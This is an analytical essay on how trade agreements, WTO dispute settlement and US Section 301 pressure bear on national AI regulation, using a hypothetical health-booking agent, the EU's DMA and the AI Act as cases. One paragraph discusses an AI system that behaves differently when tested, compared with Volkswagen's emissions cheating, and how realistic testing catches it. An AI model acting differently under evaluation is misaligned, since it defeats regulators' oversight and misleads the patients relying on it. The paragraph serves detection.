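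Irion is less confident. According to a report in European Business Review, Irion's study found that a source code clause would also protect "the interfaces of an AI system that are indispensable for audits". That is true of the code behind an interface, but it is hard to see how it could be true of the agent's answers, which every paying customer already receives. The CPTPP, USMCA and EU texts protect source code, and the USMCA also protects algorithms, but none of them mentions interfaces. An auditor who asks the agent to explain its reasoning or report its confidence receives more than a patient does, but all of it is still output.

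Other ways of checking the agent raise different problems:

- **Logs.** The regulator could ask for the records of 200 bookings and check whether urgent patients got early appointments.
- **A fingerprint of the weights.** The company calculates a short code from the weights file, which changes if anybody alters the file. The regulator can then ask whether the version on sale is the one it tested, without receiving the weights, though it would need some way to check the company's answer.
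- **A secure room.** If the regulator reads source code on the company's computers, it takes no copy, but this is still access and needs an exception. The lower risk of a leak would help Country B to show that its demand was necessary.
- **A purchase contract.** A public hospital that buys the agent can ask for the code as a term of the contract. The CPTPP and USMCA digital chapters exclude government procurement, and the EU's agreements allow voluntary disclosure in a contract.

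Tests from outside can miss a system that behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Researchers exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing any code, so varied tests under realistic conditions can catch even deliberate cheating. Country B could test the system this way by sending it photographs from ordinary phones at irregular times.

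Such tests are worse at finding causes. Suppose that the health agent misses melanomas mainly in photographs from new phones. The regulator can see the pattern in the answers, but it can't tell whether the model lacks training on such pictures or the company's program loses detail when it shrinks large files. The first fault might take months of retraining to fix and the second an afternoon. If the company's explanation isn't convincing, the regulator has good reason to ask for the part of the program that handles photographs. That request would be specific enough for the USMCA and much easier to defend under the CPTPP than a demand for the whole code and the weights before release.

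## Who enforces trade rules against AI regulation

Even if Country B's ban on health agents that act alone would fail every test a panel could apply, only governments can bring WTO cases. The company in Country A has to persuade its own government to complain, and that government may want other things from Country B. Some governments have a formal procedure for such requests. An American company can petition the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade official, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, and a European one can complain to the Commission. In 1995 Kodak petitioned the USTR over barriers that it said kept its film out of Japanese shops. The United States took the matter to the WTO and lost in 1998.

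Many investment treaties let companies sue governments, but they protect foreign investments inside a country. A company that serves Country B entirely from Country A has probably invested nothing in Country B. If Country B made the company open a subsidiary there, the company might gain a right to sue.

### A WTO case from complaint to retaliation

WTO rules give each stage of a case a time limit or a target:

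| Stage | Time under the rules |
| --- | --- |
| Consultations | 60 days before Country A may ask for a panel |
| Panel | Nine months at most, though panels often take more than a year |
| Appeal | 60 to 90 days |
| Time for Country B to comply | Normally up to 15 months |
| Arbitration on the size of any retaliation | 60 days |

Country B could delay the panel by one meeting but could not prevent it. At the second meeting, the members set up the panel unless all of them, including Country A, agree not to. The same reverse-consensus rule applies when members decide whether to adopt a ruling or authorise retaliation.

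Even a case without unusual delays would take about three years. By then, a company that replaces its model every three months would have sold a dozen versions of the health agent or gone out of business. A win would also bring the company no money, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. Country B would have to change its rule, perhaps by allowing agents whose bookings a nurse approves.

If Country B refused, Country A could ask for compensation and then for permission to retaliate, up to the value of the trade it is losing. If the company would have earned US$6 million a year from bookings in Country B, Country A could block about US$6 million a year of Country B's exports. That would not help the company, and it would hurt buyers of those exports in Country A. Antigua's award over online betting, at US$21 million a year, did not persuade the United States to comply.

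### Appeals without an Appellate Body

The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017, arguing that its members exceeded their powers. WTO rules still bar governments from adopting a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can stop the case by appealing to a tribunal with no members. It then has no duty to comply, and the winner gets no authorisation to retaliate. The United States appealed in this way in 2020 after a panel ruled against its Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods, and the EU did so the same year in a dispute with Russia.

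In April 2020 the EU, China and other WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear an appeal, and the two governments agree in advance to accept the result. More than fifty members take part, including Japan, Canada, Brazil and the UK, but the United States does not.

The arrangement has already settled a technology dispute between the EU and China. Chinese courts had been ordering owners of mobile phone patents not to pursue their cases in other countries. In July 2025 the arbitrators reversed part of a panel's ruling and found that this policy broke the WTO's intellectual property rules. A case about an AI law would depend in the same way on who was suing whom:

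| Possible complaint | Who would hear an appeal | Could the loser block the ruling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China against the EU's AI Act | MPIA arbitrators | No |
| The EU against China's chatbot rules | MPIA arbitrators | No |
| The United States against the EU's AI Act | Nobody | Yes |
| The EU or China against an American AI rule | Nobody | Yes |

Since 2021, EU law has let the EU retaliate against a country that blocks a ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body and refusing interim arbitration. That gives the United States a reason not to block a ruling the EU has won, although the EU would be retaliating without the WTO's permission and could expect American tariffs in return.

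Panels under trade agreements usually have no appeal stage, so the loser can't block a ruling by appealing it. In December 2024 a USMCA panel ruled for the United States against Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn, and Mexico withdrew them within two months. The case is a useful guide for AI because Mexico had defended a precautionary rule on a technology whose dangers scientists dispute. But even a ruling that can't be appealed depends on the loser's willingness to follow it. The United States lost a USMCA case about car parts in January 2023 and kept its own interpretation afterwards.

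### Why no AI law has reached a panel

No government appears to have brought a WTO or trade-agreement case against an AI law. China's complaint about American controls on advanced chips comes close, but it concerns goods. Other governments have raised objections to the EU's AI Act in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, but have taken them no further.

One reason is that the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties. A government can challenge a law before anyone applies it, but it would have little evidence of lost trade. Winning a case also sets a precedent that others can use against the winner. If the United States persuaded a panel that pre-release testing of AI was an unnecessary barrier, China could cite the ruling against American tests. China blocks so many foreign services that filing a complaint would invite one in return.

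Most treaty clauses that mention AI only promise cooperation, so they could not support a case. Some agreements also exclude these clauses from dispute settlement. The UK's agreement with Australia excludes its innovation chapter, which covers cooperation on emerging technologies, and RCEP similarly excludes its electronic commerce chapter.

### What a Section 301 investigation involves

The United States has mostly used tariffs and tariff threats against digital rules it dislikes. Section 301 gives the president's officials the legal power to do so. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) explains that the law permits import taxes and other sanctions against countries whose practices are "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". Under the statute, it is enough that a practice is "unfair and inequitable" and burdens American commerce,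 even if it breaks no treaty.

A company can ask the USTR for an investigation, and the USTR then has 45 days to decide whether to open one. It can also act alone. A USTR (2026) notice about the prices Germany pays for innovative medicines describes the usual steps. The USTR consults a committee of government departments, opens the investigation and must seek talks with the foreign government. It then takes written comments (by 10 August in the German case) and holds a hearing (on 22 September). It normally has twelve months to reach a decision. If it finds against the country, it can impose tariffs, or fees and restrictions on services.

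Recent investigations have moved faster than that. On 11 March 2026 USTR opened cases against 16 economies, including the EU, China, Japan and Korea, over excess manufacturing capacity, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official gazette. In November USTR (2026) announced that it had found the practices of 14 economies unreasonable, and it proposed action against them. This took about eight months even though the subject was very large, so a case about a single digital law could take less time.

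If Country A were the United States, it could use Section 301 to bypass almost every question that a WTO panel would ask about the health agent. Its officials would not need to find the right line of Country B's schedule, and Country B could not rely on the health exception before a neutral judge. The US government would bring the complaint, investigate it and decide it. WTO rules forbid members to determine breaches of WTO law on their own, and raising tariffs above a promised ceiling is normally a breach in itself. Since 2019, however, a country that wins on this point against the United States has had no way to make the ruling binding.

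US courts are a more practical limit. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the president's broadest tariffs, which rested on a law other than Section 301. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10% duty, then in July with Section 301 tariffs on goods from about 60 trading partners. It accused those partners of not doing enough to keep out products of forced labour. According to TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*, two small businesses sued over the new tariffs the next day, arguing that the government was unlawfully using Section 301 to restore the old ones.

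### The Google fine and the announced investigation

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for the largest online platforms, which the EU calls gatekeepers. American officials have opposed it for years. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed talks with the Commission about it, "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). On 21 July, with a decision on Google imminent, 25 members of Congress asked the president to open trade investigations into the EU's technology rules, according to Foo's Reuters report *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (2026).

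On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million (about US$1 billion) under the DMA. It found that Google had favoured its own services in search results and had stopped app developers from steering customers to offers outside its Play Store. The fine was about 0.25% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent company, and the DMA allows up to 10%.

Greer replied the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), where he also called two other DMA decisions, on Google's Android system and its search service, "de facto forced technology transfer". The Commission had begun those proceedings in January, and the Android one concerned whether rival AI assistants should get the same access to phones as Google's Gemini. The dispute is therefore partly about AI agents, though the DMA is a competition law.

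On 24 July the president went further in a social media post. He said the post served as notice of an immediate trade investigation, declared that the fines would be "entirely reversed" and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU. The Commission's spokesperson replied that Brussels welcomed talks but would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*).

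A Section 301 case begins only when the USTR opens it, not with a post, and the USTR must also request consultations with the EU. It published notices opening cases on German medicines and excess capacity, but apparently not on the EU's technology rules. At the end of October, the think tank ITIF was still recommending that the government open a Section 301 investigation of the DMA if negotiations failed, which would make little sense if one had already begun. A new investigation would take months, though the president could also revive a dormant case from his first term about European digital services taxes, which are taxes on the revenue of large online companies.

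The United States has continued to use tariffs to put pressure on the EU. In October, the United States again warned that it would keep tariffs on EU steel unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026), a campaigner at the digital rights network EDRi. By 1 December, the president was threatening new tariffs on EU goods, and duties on steel and aluminium were already as high as 50%, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026).

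### The EU's reply

The Commission says that its laws apply to every company and that it will not trade them away. In November 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered a steel and aluminum agreement in exchange for changes to the digital rules. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in an interview that EU regulations were "democratically adopted" (Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025)). He repeated in April 2026 that the EU could talk but could not give up anything in its legislation (Euronews (2026)).

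The claim of equal treatment is accurate for the text of the DMA but harder to defend for its results. The law selects companies by size, with thresholds such as €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover and 45 million monthly EU users. American companies own six of the seven gatekeepers that the Commission named in the law's first two years, and the seventh is ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Under the approach in *Argentina–Financial Services*, the United States could not presume discrimination from a size rule. It would have to show that smaller European platforms compete with the gatekeepers and gain from the difference in treatment. It might well succeed for some services. The EU would then need an exception, and none of the grounds in GATS Article XIV mentions competition policy.

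The AI Act is easier to defend. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on how much computing power a developer used in training, and its other duties depend on what a system does. Mistral, a French developer, has the same duties as OpenAI for the same kind of model.

American officials say the EU has promised more than this. In December 2025 Greer said that July's trade deal contained language on "no discrimination against US digital actors" (Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025)). The August joint statement setting out the deal commits both sides to address unjustified digital trade barriers. It is a political text with no tribunal, so each side can decide for itself which barriers are unjustified.

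### Lists of digital trade barriers

Every spring the USTR publishes the *National Trade Estimate*, a country-by-country report on foreign trade barriers, and uses it to set priorities for the next year. Companies and lobby groups send in complaints the autumn before. In October 2026 the technology lobby group CCIA (2026) listed 778 barriers in 76 countries, including data localization, platform rules, digital services taxes and new copyright laws that limit how American companies train AI.

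The total is a poor measure of how much trade the rules prevent, since a tax on one kind of advertising and a national ban on data transfers could each count once. CCIA says that barriers are increasing, but this year's filing also added three categories, including satellites and submarine cables. The copyright complaint is more informative about AI rules. It treats rules on training data as trade barriers, although a country that lets authors refuse to have their books copied normally applies the rule to its own developers too.

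ITIF wants the USTR to give a separate section to "non-tariff attacks", meaning rules that look neutral but in practice fall almost entirely on American companies. Balbontin and Nagrath (2026), in *Comments of ITIF*, count US$21.7 billion in fines that foreign governments imposed on American technology companies between 2018 and July 2026. Their strongest figure concerns Korea, where the average surcharge on American firms from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times the Korean average. They report that the gap remains without abuse-of-dominance cases. But such surcharges usually depend on sales, and the American firms that Korea fines include some of the largest companies in the world. Comparing firms with similar sales and offences would give much better evidence of bias.

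The filing recommends a Section 301 case against the EU only if talks fail, and only with targeted remedies that avoid harming the wider trade relationship. The filing is more cautious than the president's post, and it concerns the DMA rather than the AI Act.

Retaliation could still reach AI companies. In December 2025 the USTR warned that American law allows "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and named European firms that had enjoyed free access to the US market, among them SAP, DHL and Mistral AI (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). A special fee on Mistral's chatbot would be hard to reconcile with GATS, because the United States fully opened computer services to foreign suppliers in the 1990s. The EU could win that case before a panel, but the United States could then block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which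 has no members to hear the appeal.

### Promises in US reciprocal trade agreements

Since 2025 the United States has also asked for digital promises in return for lower tariffs. In an agreement with Washington signed in October 2025, Malaysia promises not to discriminate against American digital services, to allow data transfers for business, and not to demand source code or other technology as a condition of doing business there. It also agrees to consult the US before signing a digital trade agreement with any other partner that would jeopardise essential US interests. Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day. Each agreement takes effect only after both governments have finished their domestic procedures and notified each other.

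Malaysia and Cambodia made most of the promises in their agreements with the United States, and no independent panel enforces them. If the United States thinks that Malaysia has broken a promise, it can hold consultations and then raise tariffs again. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling weakened the bargain for both sides by removing the legal basis for the tariffs that the agreements had lowered. Despite having signed, both countries were among the 16 economies in the March Section 301 investigation.

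These deals could also create a problem under GATS. Suppose Country B promised the United States not to inspect the source code of American health agents but kept inspecting those from Country A. Country A could demand the same treatment under the most-favoured-nation rule, whatever Country B committed to in its schedule. Country B could refuse only if its deal with the United States liberalised services trade broadly enough to count as a full trade agreement, and a short list of digital promises would not. A government that relaxes a digital rule for one country may therefore have to relax it for every WTO member.

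### Has the pressure changed any rules?

The evidence is strongest for taxes and charges on large companies, and weakest for AI law:

| Rule | American pressure | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's digital services tax | The president broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025 | Canada announced two days later that it would repeal the tax |
| Canada's charge on streaming services | Objections to a rise from 5% to 15% of Canadian revenue in May 2026 | The government ordered a review in June, then pledged public money to replace the 5% charge |
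| France's digital services tax | Repeated tariff threats | The rate did not rise to 6%, but the tax remains |
| The EU's Digital Markets Act | High steel tariffs and threats of new ones | The EU kept the law and fined Google |
| The EU's AI Act | Demands to ease digital rules | The EU postponed the main duties |

Canada's tax is the clearest case. The United States requested formal consultations over it under the USMCA in August 2024, but ten months later the tax was still in place. When the United States then threatened to end trade talks, Canada agreed to drop the tax within a weekend, just before the first payments were due. Canada sells about three quarters of its exports to the United States, so few other countries would be as easy to pressure.

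On streaming, Balbontin and Nagrath attribute the backlash largely to American pressure. The order of events supports them, though their organisation had campaigned against the rule. In April, Greer claimed credit for France's decision not to raise its tax, saying "we've helped prevent that" (The Korea Times (2026)). The effect of American pressure is less clear in that case, because the French government had itself opposed the increase, which members of parliament had proposed, and France has kept its 3% tax through seven years of American threats.

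The postponement of the AI Act looks at first like a concession to the United States. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and five days later Lutnick and Greer were in Brussels linking steel tariffs to digital rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained the plan to ease AI and data rules at that meeting (Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules*). European officials have also pointed to such delays in response to American complaints (Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025)).

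But the EU had good domestic reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and in July 2025 dozens of large European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause. The final amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office more power over agents and banned "nudification" apps, which the EU would hardly have done if it were simply giving way to Washington. American pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on, but the EU would probably have postponed the duties without it. The United States did not lower its steel tariffs in return.

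Pressure may have its largest effect on rules that governments never adopt, which are hard to count. ITIF asks the USTR to raise concerns about several foreign bills before they take effect. One is a Brazilian bill on digital markets that the Brazilian government expects to cover only five to ten companies, most of them American. A smaller country's ministry drafting a licence for health agents will have seen what happened to Canada's tax and may leave out a clause that trade law would have allowed.
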